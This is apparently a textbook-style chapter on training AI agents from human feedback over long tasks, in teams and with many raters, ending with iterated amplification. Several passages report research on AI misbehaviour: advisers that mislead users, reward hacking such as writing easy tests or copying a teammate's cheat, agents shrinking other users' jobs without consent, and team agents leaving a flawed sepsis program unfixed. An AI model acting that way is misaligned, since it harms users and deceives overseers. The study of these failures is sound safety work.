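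They also recruited 200 people to shop with one of two trained advisers. Participants rated the adviser after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
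| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The ratings before the outcome are nearly identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the honest adviser.

Simulation also removes the wait for real outcomes, which makes it attractive for slow tasks. But the outcome in this study was a single fact the simulator could look up: whether a product had a feature. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that more complex, multi-stage situations will need other forms of simulation. They also argue that a flawed world model does less harm than a flawed prediction by the user, because the AI's advice can't distort the world model. That removes the incentive to mislead the user, but the agent can still exploit existing errors in the simulator. If the simulator overrates one brand, training will teach the adviser to recommend that brand.

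Real users change their minds too, according to a small study. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation, then asks again when a related email suggests they may have acted on it. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their trust in the chatbot's answer changed in 40 of those conversations and fell in 32 of them. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's description of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

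Another participant, however, raised the scores for accuracy and relevance after reading several papers on the subject. The drop in trust was the only statistically significant change among five qualities (p = 0.045), which is weak evidence with so few people. The repeated questions also made one participant more critical of chatbots in general. An email on the same topic doesn't prove that anybody followed the advice, so some of the second ratings may not reflect an outcome.

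### Rewarding steps instead of outcomes

If outcomes come too late or provide too little information, people can judge the work as it progresses. Researchers call this *process supervision*, as opposed to *outcome supervision*. They have compared the two most carefully in mathematics, where each line of a solution is a step.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, used primary-school problems. One language model learned to imitate full solutions written by people, and another trained only on whether its final answers were right. They did about equally well on final answers, with errors on 22.3% and 23.5% of problems. But among the correct answers, 11.4% of the imitator's solutions contained a mistake in the reasoning, compared with 19.8% for the model trained on outcomes. In one case that model wrote that "there are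 2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. (The exact rates are uncertain, because raters often disagreed about what counted as a mistake.)

Outcome labels took far less effort to produce, since a final answer is one to four tokens long and a full solution is hundreds. A reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right still agreed with people's judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step is easier for a network than working out the answer. Training against this reward model, instead of directly against the final answers, cut reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%.

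A reward model can do some of the credit assignment by itself, at least in mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. Uesato and colleagues warn that this may not hold elsewhere. An agent may get a better rating by manipulating its user, and outcome labels would then train the reward model to score manipulation as a good step.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder problems and used much more feedback. Contractors gave about 800,000 labels to the steps of 75,000 solutions. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. A solution with 20 steps, each 98% likely to be correct, scores $0.98^{20}$, or about 0.67.

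Lightman and colleagues had a language model write many solutions to each problem and used a reward model trained on step labels to pick one. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the picks were right 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The two reward models had different training data, so the team also ran a smaller comparison on identical solutions, using the large reward model instead of humans to label them. Step labels again gave better results at every amount of data. The team attributes this to easier credit assignment. On a hard problem, nearly every attempt contains an error somewhere, so marking the whole attempt wrong gives little information, whereas a step label shows where the error is.

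They think the earlier study found so little difference in final answers because it had few step labels. A few step labels work about as well as many outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appears as their number grows. However, the experiment didn't train the language model by RL on these rewards, so it couldn't show how reliable they remain under optimization. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in the network that produces them. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), step-level reward models also typically fail on math problems harder than those in the two standard sets used in these studies.

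How much more work step labels take than outcome labels depends on whether a program can check the final answer. If it can, outcome labels take almost no human effort. If it can't, a person has to read the solution until they find a mistake, and Lightman and colleagues point out that marking the mistake then takes hardly any extra effort. This favors step labels for tasks that have no answer key.

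It is often unclear what counts as a correct step for an agent. A line of algebra is right or wrong as soon as it is written, but whether a robot should have bought ten kilos of potatoes depends on what it cooks later. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that researchers who use step-level reward models for agents have to estimate an action's value from the eventual outcome. These step rewards can divide credit or blame for the outcome among many actions, but researchers still have to wait for the outcome.

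This has renewed interest in using outcome labels to train models to judge individual steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to reason through a solution and then judge whether it is correct, rewarding only the final verdict. The model also gets better at checking individual steps, since finding a faulty step makes a correct verdict more likely. This fits what Uesato and colleagues found, and it depends on the same condition, that faulty steps make the outcome wrong.

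### Feedback at several levels

The owner could judge the robot's work each day, rather than after every step or only at the end of the month. Leike and colleagues suggest pairing such hierarchical feedback with an agent that also works in levels. One part of the kitchen robot would plan the week, and another would chop the onions. Each part would learn from feedback on its own work, so neither would have to work out which of the month's actions led to a result.

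In the earlier calculation, an agent that took 1,000 steps per episode and received one verdict at the end needed about 4,000 episodes. If a person instead scores each of ten 100-step stages, and the stage scores add up to the final score, the agent needs about 400. The person still gives about 4,000 verdicts, but each covers a tenth of the work, so the total watching time falls by a factor of ten.

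The scores for each stage of a task rarely add up to an accurate score for the whole, because one stage can affect later ones. For example, a day of excellent dinners may use up the food for the rest of the week. The person who scores the stages has to foresee such effects, or someone has to judge the whole task and correct the stage scores afterward.

### Short-sighted agents with far-sighted approval

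An agent that plans far ahead can plan to influence its own feedback. *Myopic* reinforcement learning prevents such plans by having the agent maximize only the reward for its current action. This means setting the discount factor $\gamma$ to zero in the sum of rewards $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$. A myopic robot has no reason to disable its off switch to collect more reward later.

The agent can still do useful long-term work if the person giving the reward thinks ahead, as TAMER's trainers are supposed to. COACH, a related algorithm from 2017, treats the feedback as an *advantage*, meaning how much better the action was than what the agent usually does. Leike and colleagues note that a person could use either algorithm to teach a backflip without being able to do one themselves.

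The drawback of myopic agents, as with TAMER, is that the user must handle credit assignment and spot long-term harm. A myopic AlphaGo with a human trainer would probably never have played move 37. Leike and colleagues think myopic agents may suffice where people find credit assignment fairly easy, and could serve as parts of larger systems.

In 2025, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the idea for language models under the name MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In one of their experiments, a model first writes the tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary RL, it can learn to write tests that are easy to pass. With MONA, the only reward for writing the tests is the overseer's approval of them, so making them easy brings no reward later.

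However, far-sighted approval still depends on the overseer's foresight, which an agent can influence within a single step. Myopic training doesn't stop the television adviser from lying if the customer approves of the lie as soon as they hear it. It removes the incentive for schemes that are rewarded only in later steps, but the overseer still has to catch those that work within a single step.

### When the agent changes the user

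Chatbots also have reason to plan beyond the next reply. A good tutor may ask a question that is unhelpful by itself but leads the student to the answer three replies later. In 2024, Lior Shani and colleagues proposed learning from comparisons of whole conversations, so that such a question can be rewarded. Raters then have more to read, and the RL algorithm again has to divide the credit from one judgment among many replies. The feedback also still covers only the conversation, whereas Gebreegziabher and colleagues are interested in what happens after it.

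A longer task gives the agent more opportunity to change the person who will judge it. Suppose the kitchen robot's cooking is mediocre, and the owner rates it 6 out of 10 all month. The owner would rate frozen pizza 4 at first, but 8 after a month of getting used to it. A robot trained on end-of-month ratings will serve pizza, although the owner would have rejected that plan on the first day. The robot hasn't lied and the owner's final rating is sincere, but that rating can't settle which plan was better, because the month of pizza changed the owner's standards.

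Always using the original preferences doesn't work well either. People take up running or learn a language partly to become someone who enjoys it, and a robot bound to their original preferences could never help with that. Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem formally in 2024, using a model in which the agent's actions can change the user's reward function. They compared eight ways of defining the agent's objective and found that all of them either risked encouraging influence the user wouldn't want or made the agent too cautious to be useful.

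Feedback on single actions partly protects users from manipulation. Uesato and colleagues consider an assistant that interacts with the same user over a long time. If it trains on overall satisfaction, it can earn more reward by steering the user toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the user instead rates each action when it happens, the assistant may still shift their preferences by accident, but the shift doesn't raise the reward for the action that caused it. Developers could also keep rewarding overall satisfaction and penalize any manipulation they notice. Uesato and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because changes in preferences are hard to measure, and many actions that look innocent individually can add up to a large effect.

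## Why do several agents or several people make feedback harder to obtain?

The kitchen robot has so far worked alone for one owner, the same case that Leike and colleagues limited themselves to. If the owner buys a second robot, she can tell that an evening went well without knowing which robot was responsible. Once some friends move in too, the people in the house may not agree on what a good evening is.

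### Which robot deserves the credit?

Two robots clear the table, and the owner compares two clips. In clip 1, robot A stacks the plates while robot B wipes the table. In clip 2, A carries the plates one by one while B sweeps the floor. The owner picks clip 1. Suppose the reward model gives each robot its own reward and adds the two together. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between the clips' totals, so very different explanations fit the choice equally well:

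| Explanation | A's reward, clip 1 minus clip 2 | B's reward, clip 1 minus clip 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking is good, wiping is bad | +5 | −3 | +2 |
| Stacking is bad, wiping is good | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| Both are slightly better | +1 | +1 | +2 |

All three explanations predict that the owner picks clip 1 with probability 0.88. But a reward model that learns the first explanation will train B to stop wiping, and one that learns the second will train B to wipe more.

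A third clip in which A stacks and B sweeps would help distinguish the two explanations, because only B's behavior differs from clip 1. If the first explanation is right, the owner should prefer this clip to clip 1 about 95% of the time, and if the second is right, less than 1% of the time. More clips of the same kind don't help, because the data contain only the sum of the two rewards as long as A stacks whenever B wipes.

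Sometimes agents can't be given separate credit, because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. If one agent throws plates to another, the throw is useful when the second agent is ready to catch them and harmful when it is busy sweeping. A reward model can score combinations of actions instead, but five robots with ten ways of working each already have 100,000 combinations.

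The value of an action also changes as the robots learn. Suppose they must pass each other in a narrow kitchen, and B keeps left in the early clips. The owner then prefers clips in which A keeps left too. If B later learns to keep right, training on those comparisons teaches A to walk into B. A single agent needs fresh feedback mainly because its own behavior changes, but an agent in a team can also need it because a teammate's behavior changes.

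### Why data on good teamwork is not enough

The clip that settled the question about B showed one robot changing its behavior while the other kept to its own. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that some learning problems can't be solved without data of this kind. They studied agents that learn from a fixed set of comparisons and may have different rewards, with a separate set of preferences for each agent. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. The distance from this goal is

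$$\text{Nash-Gap}(\pi) = \sum_i \Big[ \max_{\pi_i'} V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) \Big],$$

where $V_i$ is the total reward agent $i$ can expect and $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' policies. Each bracket measures how much one agent could gain by deviating alone.

For a single agent, data that cover the best policy are enough in theory, because a cautious learner can stick to behavior it has evidence about. To see why this fails for two agents, suppose each robot works for a different owner, and both want the stove. Each can share it or grab it. Here are the rewards in two possible kitchens:

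| | Kitchen 1 | Kitchen 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both grab | 1 each | 1 each |
| One grabs alone | 2 for the grabber, 2 for the sharer | 5 for the grabber, 0 for the sharer |

In kitchen 1, sharing is better for each robot whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is that both share. In kitchen 2, grabbing is always better, so the only equilibrium is that both grab. If every clip shows both robots sharing or both grabbing, the owners give the same answers in either kitchen. The data then include the equilibrium, but no learner can tell from them which outcome it is.

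Zhang and colleagues prove that *unilateral coverage* is enough, which means the data must cover the equilibrium and every case in which only one agent deviates from it. For five robots with ten ways of working each, that is 46 combinations instead of all 100,000. But the learner doesn't know the equilibrium in advance, so nobody can list the 46 and film them. The algorithm in the proof is also too slow to run in practice.

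The team therefore tested a simpler method on four games, using preferences simulated from the true scores. In one game, Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver food together. Data from expert pairs alone led to an average score of 3. When a quarter of the data came from pairs acting at random, the score rose to 35. When another quarter came from an expert paired with a weaker cook, it reached 222. A second learning algorithm showed the same pattern, but a third scored zero with or without the mixed pairs. The choice of data made no difference in the simplest game, and in a chase game that requires precise moves, expert data mattered more than variety.

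The proof doesn't fully explain the Overcooked result. Both cooks share one score, so in principle a learner could treat them as a single agent, and data on the best behavior would be enough. A more likely explanation is that the reward model needs both better and worse play to compare. Zhang and colleagues point out that expert teams often follow a fixed routine from the start, so a reward model can learn to recognize the routine instead of what makes the play good. When an expert is paired with a weaker cook, good play no longer always comes with the routine.

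### Feedback on one agent at a time

The obvious remedy is to ask about each agent separately. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives every agent its own teacher, who compares clips based only on that agent's contribution. Each teacher's answers train a separate reward model, and the agents learn to maximize the sum of the predicted rewards. People don't have to judge attackers, defenders and supporters all at once, and the method works for agents whose jobs are too different to compare. In three small games and a simulated phone factory, agents trained this way did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

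The method's guarantee assumes that a teacher prefers a change in an agent's behavior exactly when the change improves the whole team's result. The teacher therefore has to solve most of the credit assignment problem. Someone who watches only the first machine in the factory may prefer that it run at full speed, even while parts pile up in front of the second. Mu and colleagues add a penalty for conflicts between one agent's preferences and the summed reward, which should catch some of these cases. Their teachers were hand-written rules that already took teamwork into account, so the experiments don't show whether people can do the same. The method also guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, and a team can be stuck in a bad one if improving requires two agents to change together.

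Alternatively, people can judge the whole team and let the algorithm divide the credit among the agents. *O-MAPL* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2025) learns a value function for each agent and combines them in a weighted sum, which has to reproduce the team comparisons. The weights depend on the situation. Like DPO, it doesn't train a separate reward model. In simulated battles between two teams of ten, its agents won 54% of the time with one set of units, compared with 29% when each agent learned from the same comparisons independently. The weighted sum makes learning manageable, but if two agents always change their behavior together, many ways of dividing the credit between them still fit the comparisons.

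*M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collects new feedback as the team changes during training. Training pauses up to five times so that a person can watch videos of the current team and comment in ordinary language. A language model works out which agent each comment is about and turns it into a reward. For example, "the red chef needs to be responsible for getting the onion" becomes a reward for being close to the onion. In a version of Overcooked with three cooks, this led to an average score of 103, compared with 43 when the person commented only at the start. Bad advice did little damage, because the system gives a comment less weight if the team's score doesn't improve. But this safeguard can't be used on tasks that have no score, where people's judgment matters most.

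Fresh feedback also helped in teams of language models. In *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of small models to write summaries, program, call software tools or plan trips together. With the same total of 80 comparisons, the method with a reward model did better on all four tasks when the comparisons came in four rounds instead of all at once. On programming, the share of problems solved rose from 46% to 60%. The DPO version improved on three tasks and got slightly worse at planning trips.

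The choice of solutions to compare the team's work with also mattered. When Liu and colleagues used solutions from a larger model that could see everything both agents saw, the programming score fell from 61% to 20%, even though these were potentially better examples. An agent that sees half the problem can't imitate a solution that depends on seeing all of it. So feedback for a team has to favor behavior that the team can produce with the information each member has.

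Of these four methods, only the one with spoken-language comments used human feedback. Bui and colleagues report that no human-labeled preference datasets existed for multi-agent reinforcement learning, so they used labels from a rule or from GPT-4o. Liu's experiments used labels from a program that had access to the true reward.

### Harm that appears only in the group

Judging agents one at a time has a more basic weakness, because some failures are not visible in any single agent. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of the nine agents in a group could request option A, request option B or wait. A group finished all its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In one condition, all nine agents in a group saw the same random number, and in another, the researchers redistributed the same numbers so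 that every agent in a group saw a different one. Across all 24 groups, the agents in both conditions therefore read the same collection of prompts. The total number of requests for A hardly changed, at 158 compared with 160 out of 216. But different numbers produced more mixed groups, and nine of them finished every job. A rater who saw the agents' choices one by one, without knowing which group each agent was in, could not have found this difference.

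Three studies from late 2026 found group effects in more realistic work. They tested finished models without training them on preferences, so they can show what judging each agent separately would miss, but not whether preference training would cause or fix these effects.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude models built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both, so the builders had to choose. The work was done either by one agent or by eight coders under a manager agent. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's program caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. With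 two weaker models, the gaps were 1 and 5 points. On a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, at 3 points, so a model's result on one task predicted its result on the other poorly.

The main cause in the sepsis task was *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. These three behaviors statistically account for 84% of the gap, although they explain the news results much less well. Each coder had mostly done what the manager asked, so a rater reading one coder's work would find little to object to and might even reward it for staying within its task. Having the agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The best remedy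 was to write down safety requirements for the whole system and put one agent in charge of meeting them, with permission to change anyone's code. This would also make feedback easier to use, since that agent would be responsible for acting on a bad verdict on the whole system.

In the sepsis task, all the agents worked toward the same goals, but in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent had a different user. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent serving everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. A team with one agent per researcher achieved 30%, even though the agents could message one another. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share of agents that did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen. It looks harmless for one agent to wait,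 but the budget goes unused when most of them do.

Judging only the group's result would cause a different problem, because it would tend to encourage agents to interfere with other users' jobs. Agents based on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank such jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, and runs with this kind of interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it. Teams can perform well with better instructions, though. In a simulated clinic, improving every agent's instructions raised the team's success rate with Opus 5 from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.

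Agents can also pick up bad behavior from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. In one experiment with GPT-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, and 94% did when they could read a record in which a teammate's cheat was marked as accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. The spread also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

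A judge's mistakes do more harm when agents share a record, because every agent that reads a wrong approval may treat it as permission, whereas in ordinary preference training it is one bad label among thousands. Correcting the judge isn't enough. Even when an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. With one cheater in the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

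### When majority preferences form a cycle

Paliskara and colleagues could calculate the best result for a group because they had given every job a value. Real users would have to agree on those values first, and a vote doesn't always settle the matter. Suppose three people share the kitchen robot and rank three dinners:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Pasta | Curry | Soup |
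| Ben | Curry | Soup | Pasta |
| Cleo | Soup | Pasta | Curry |

Suppose two of three people prefer pasta to curry, two prefer curry to soup, and two prefer soup to pasta. A reward function that agreed with the majority would need $r(\text{pasta}) > r(\text{curry}) > r(\text{soup}) > r(\text{pasta})$, which is impossible. Each person is consistent, so this cycle, unlike those in one person's choices, appears only when someone pools the answers.

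If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three dinners the same reward, as it would if nobody had a preference. If the robot asks about pasta and curry ten times as often as about the other pairs, the best fit is about 0.3 for pasta, 0 for soup and −0.3 for curry. The choice of questions has put pasta first, although two of the three people prefer soup to pasta.

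The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the 18th century. With three people and three options, they occur once in 18 times if all rankings are equally likely, and more often with more options. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings avoids every problem of this kind. With three or more options, any rule that always produces a consistent group ranking must break at least one of three modest conditions:

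- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person always gets their way.

### Differences that the data don't record

Pooling can mislead even without a cycle. Suppose ten guests compare a cake with nuts to one without. Nine slightly prefer the nuts, and the tenth is allergic. The cake with nuts wins 90% of the comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward that is higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. But if the nuts are worth +1 to each of the nine and −50 to the tenth, their average value is −4.1.

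The model is wrong because it assumes that people prefer an option more strongly when it is chosen more often. In a group, frequency mostly reflects how many people agree, so an allergic guest's answer counts no more than anyone else's.

In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell studied such cases as *hidden context*, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data. They showed that ordinary preference learning then ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that rewards an option for each comparison it wins, rather than by average benefit. They suggested learning a range of possible rewards for each option instead of a single number. A wide range for the nut cake would alert the developer to a disagreement that the average hides. It wouldn't show who disagrees or why, so someone would still have to find out about the allergy.

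### Raters who answer strategically

So far everyone has answered honestly. But people who know that their answers will train the robot may do better by lying. Suppose three of five housemates rank pasta first, curry second and soup third, while the other two put curry first, pasta second and soup third. If each of them compares every pair once, the dinners win this many comparisons:

| | Pasta | Curry | Soup |
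|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| The two curry lovers claim to prefer soup to pasta | 6 | 7 | 2 |

When every pair comes up equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by their number of wins. The lie therefore puts curry first, although three of the five people still prefer pasta to curry. Nobody can detect the lie from the answers, because some people really do prefer soup to pasta. The result also violates Arrow's second condition, because the order of pasta and curry changed although nobody changed their answer about that pair.

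A better voting rule can't fully remove the temptation to lie. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner and any of three or more options can win, then either one person always decides or somebody can sometimes gain by lying. For RLHF, Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single strategic rater can badly distort the result of existing methods. They also showed that with $k$ raters, any method that never rewards lying can do $k$ times worse than the best policy in some cases.

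Lying is easier to prevent when people only disagree about an amount. Suppose five people want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 chilies in the curry. The average is 4, but the person who wants 6 can raise it to 6 by asking for 16. The median is also 4, and it stays there however much that person exaggerates. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a cautious version of the median for rewards. Their method nearly removes the incentive to lie and approaches the best policy as the numbers of raters and comparisons grow. However, a median also ignores sincere strong feelings, so it would stay at 4 even if the person asking for 2 chilies had an ulcer and would suffer badly from 4.

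Developers can also treat dishonest answers as corrupted data and look for training methods that tolerate some corruption. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) applies this approach to several agents that learn from a fixed dataset.

### What social choice and game theory can offer

One way to handle a cycle is to randomize. In 2023, Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed training a language model toward a policy that no other policy beats in more than half of comparisons. For Ann, Ben and Cleo, that means serving each dinner a third of the time. This method needs no reward function and treats the three people equally. But a chatbot trained this way may give different answers to the same question, which is less acceptable for medical advice than for dinner. The method also counts only which option wins each comparison, so it would still serve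 the nut cake.

Another proposal, from Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues in 2024, is to learn separate reward models for groups of raters with similar preferences, then maximize the reward of the least satisfied group. This would leave out the nuts, provided the allergic guest forms a group of their own. But it can let a small group that dislikes everything control the result. It also requires comparing how satisfied different people are, and choices are a poor basis for that because careless answers and weak preferences look the same in a Bradley-Terry model.

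Economists have designed mechanisms that discourage people from misstating their preferences by charging them for influence. In a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, each person states how much every option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Anyone whose statement changes the winner pays the value the others lose from that change, so a person acting alone gains nothing by exaggerating. However, people have to put a price on their preferences, the rich can afford more influence than the poor, and raters can still manipulate the result by coordinating their statements.

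When people don't have to share a result, the developer can learn a separate reward for each person instead of putting the choice to a vote, so that a household robot makes pasta for Ann and curry for Ben. Each person then has to give more feedback, and an agent trained on one person's approval has an incentive to flatter that person. Separate rewards also can't settle decisions that affect the whole household, such as whether the robot may cook with nuts at all.

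## How does iterated amplification train on tasks people cannot judge?

A city planner choosing between two designs for a public transit system can't try them out first. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018 for tasks like this. The method depends on the planner being able to split a question she can't answer into easier ones.

### Splitting the question

Suppose the planner has an AI agent, X, that answers questions moderately well. If she asks X which design is better, she gets a snap judgment. So she asks several copies of X narrower questions about which design is more useful, which costs less, and what could go wrong with each. She can split these questions further, for example by asking separately about the costs of construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. To estimate the construction cost, she could ask about comparable projects.

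She then combines the answers, which takes value judgments as well as facts, such as how much risk to accept or how to weigh costs today against costs in twenty years. X trains to give her combined answer directly when it gets the original question. The next time she asks something similar, every copy of X is a little better, so she can combine their answers into a better one, which X then trains to give.

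Christiano and colleagues write $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ for a person $H$ and several copies of an agent $X$ working on a question together. $X$ learns from this combined system rather than from $H$ alone, as an agent normally would.

The method assumes that a person with several copies of X can do better than one copy alone. The teamwork doesn't have to be efficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one. Christiano and colleagues compare the copies to a human organization, but with some advantages. The copies can work one after another on a task that can't be done in parallel, and they have no office politics, because each copy is trained only to answer its question.

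### Four processes at once

A planner can't answer millions of training questions, so a second model, the *human predictor* $H'$, learns to imitate her part of the work. It only has to learn which subquestions she asks and how she combines the answers, which should take much less data than learning to solve the whole task. Training then consists of four processes that run in parallel:

1. $H$ answers a sample of questions with help from X. For a question $Q$, she asks a subquestion $Q_1$, gets X's answer $A_1$, and continues up to $Q_k$ and $A_k$ before giving her final answer $A$. The system records every step.
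2. $H'$ trains on these records to predict her subquestions and final answers.
3. $H'$ takes her place and answers many more questions with the help of X. This system is $\text{Amplify}^{H'}(X)$.
4. X trains by supervised learning to give the answers from the third process in a single step.

$H'$ has to keep learning because X's answers keep changing, and a planner who gets nonsense in reply to a subquestion will act differently from one who gets a careful estimate. To make training more stable, the copies of X that answer subquestions use an average of X's recent versions instead of the latest one.

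Each training answer involves only one level of splitting. X never has to reproduce the split and may find a shortcut that treats the question as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this important because working on the pieces of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than considering them together.

### Thirteen moves in three rounds

One task from the 2018 experiments is simple enough to do by hand. It can be pictured with eight chairs, each with a card that names the chair to move to next. No two cards name the same chair, so the cards define a *permutation*, $\sigma$. The task is to find $\sigma^{k}(x)$, the chair that someone starting on chair $x$ reaches after $k$ moves. For example, if the cards lead from chair 1 to 4, 7, 2, 8, 5, 3, 6 and back to 1, where does someone who starts on chair 1 end up after 13 moves?

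$H$ can read one card at a time but never sees all of them together. She follows two rules, one for even numbers of moves and one for odd numbers:

$$\sigma^{2k}(x) = \sigma^k\big(\sigma^k(x)\big), \qquad \sigma^{2k+1}(x) = \sigma\big(\sigma^k(\sigma^k(x))\big).$$

She splits the thirteen moves into 6, 6 and 1. She asks X where six moves from chair 1 lead, and the answer is chair 3. She asks another copy of X where six moves from chair 3 lead, and the answer is chair 8. The card on chair 8 sends her to chair 5, which is correct. Six moves split in the same way into 3 and 3, and three moves split into single moves, for which she only has to read the cards.

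At the start of training X answers at random, so $H$ can rely only on the cards. That is enough for two or three moves, and X learns to copy those answers. From then on, each round roughly doubles the range:

| Round | X can already answer | $H$ with X's help can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 2–3 moves |
| 2 | Up to 3 moves | 4–7 moves |
| 3 | Up to 7 moves | 8–15 moves |
| 4 | Up to 15 moves | 16–31 moves |
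| 5 | Up to 31 moves | 32–63 moves |

In practice the rounds overlap because all four processes run continuously. Without training, a question about 63 moves would need a tree of 31 people, each handling one split or reading a few cards. After five rounds, X answers it alone. Christiano and colleagues write that, if all goes well, the final agent approximates "an exponentially large team of copies of H."

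### What the experiments found

The team tested five tasks of this kind. In each, X received a set of facts, such as the cards on the chairs, and had to answer questions about them. The problem size started at 8 and increased, up to 64, whenever X could predict at least 85% of its training answers.

| Task | How to split a question | Calls to the decomposer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a permutation for up to 63 moves | Halve the number of moves | 7,000 |
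| Find the value of a variable defined by other variables | Find the values of the two variables it depends on | 6,000 |
| Add up all values that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* | Put 0, then 1, in the first blank and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a network | Find the first stop on the way, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |

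For comparison, the team trained the same kind of network by ordinary supervised learning, which took tens of millions of examples with correct answers. Iterated amplification reached similar accuracy with, at worst, a modest slowdown, and needed only the 6,000 to 24,000 demonstrations of splitting and combining listed in the table. It used about twice as much computation per question because the system had to produce its own answers before X could learn from them.

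Supervised learning used the correct answers, so amplification was unlikely to beat it. The experiments were meant to show that training stays stable when X learns from a target that depends on X itself and nobody supplies answers to the full questions. They show this convincingly, at least for puzzles like these.

In the distance task, splitting a problem can also mean asking a subquestion that is as hard as the original. To find the first stop on the way to a destination, the decomposer asks X that same question to get one candidate, then gets a second from another copy of X or by picking a random neighbor. It checks that both are next to the starting point and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. This checking and comparison improves X's guesses.

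But a program took the place of $H$ in every experiment. It split each question by a fixed rule, so the results say nothing about whether people can split real questions, or whether a network could learn to imitate them when they do. Christiano and colleagues say so plainly. They list three other simplifications:

- The tasks had known answers, which made it easy to measure success. The method is meant for tasks that don't.
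- X learned by copying answers. For many real tasks, the team expected to learn a reward model from $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$ instead and train X with RL, which would bring back the risk that X exploits the reward model's mistakes.
- The training questions already included every kind of subquestion that would come up. For transit systems, someone would have to make sure that X also trains on questions about interest rates and waiting times.

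### The resemblance to AlphaZero

Iterated amplification closely resembles *expert iteration*, which Thomas Anthony and colleagues published in 2017, and AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play. AlphaZero has a network that suggests moves without searching ahead. A search then uses the network to explore many continuations and find a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network trains to predict the result of the search, so the next search starts from a better network. The network corresponds to X and the search to $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$.

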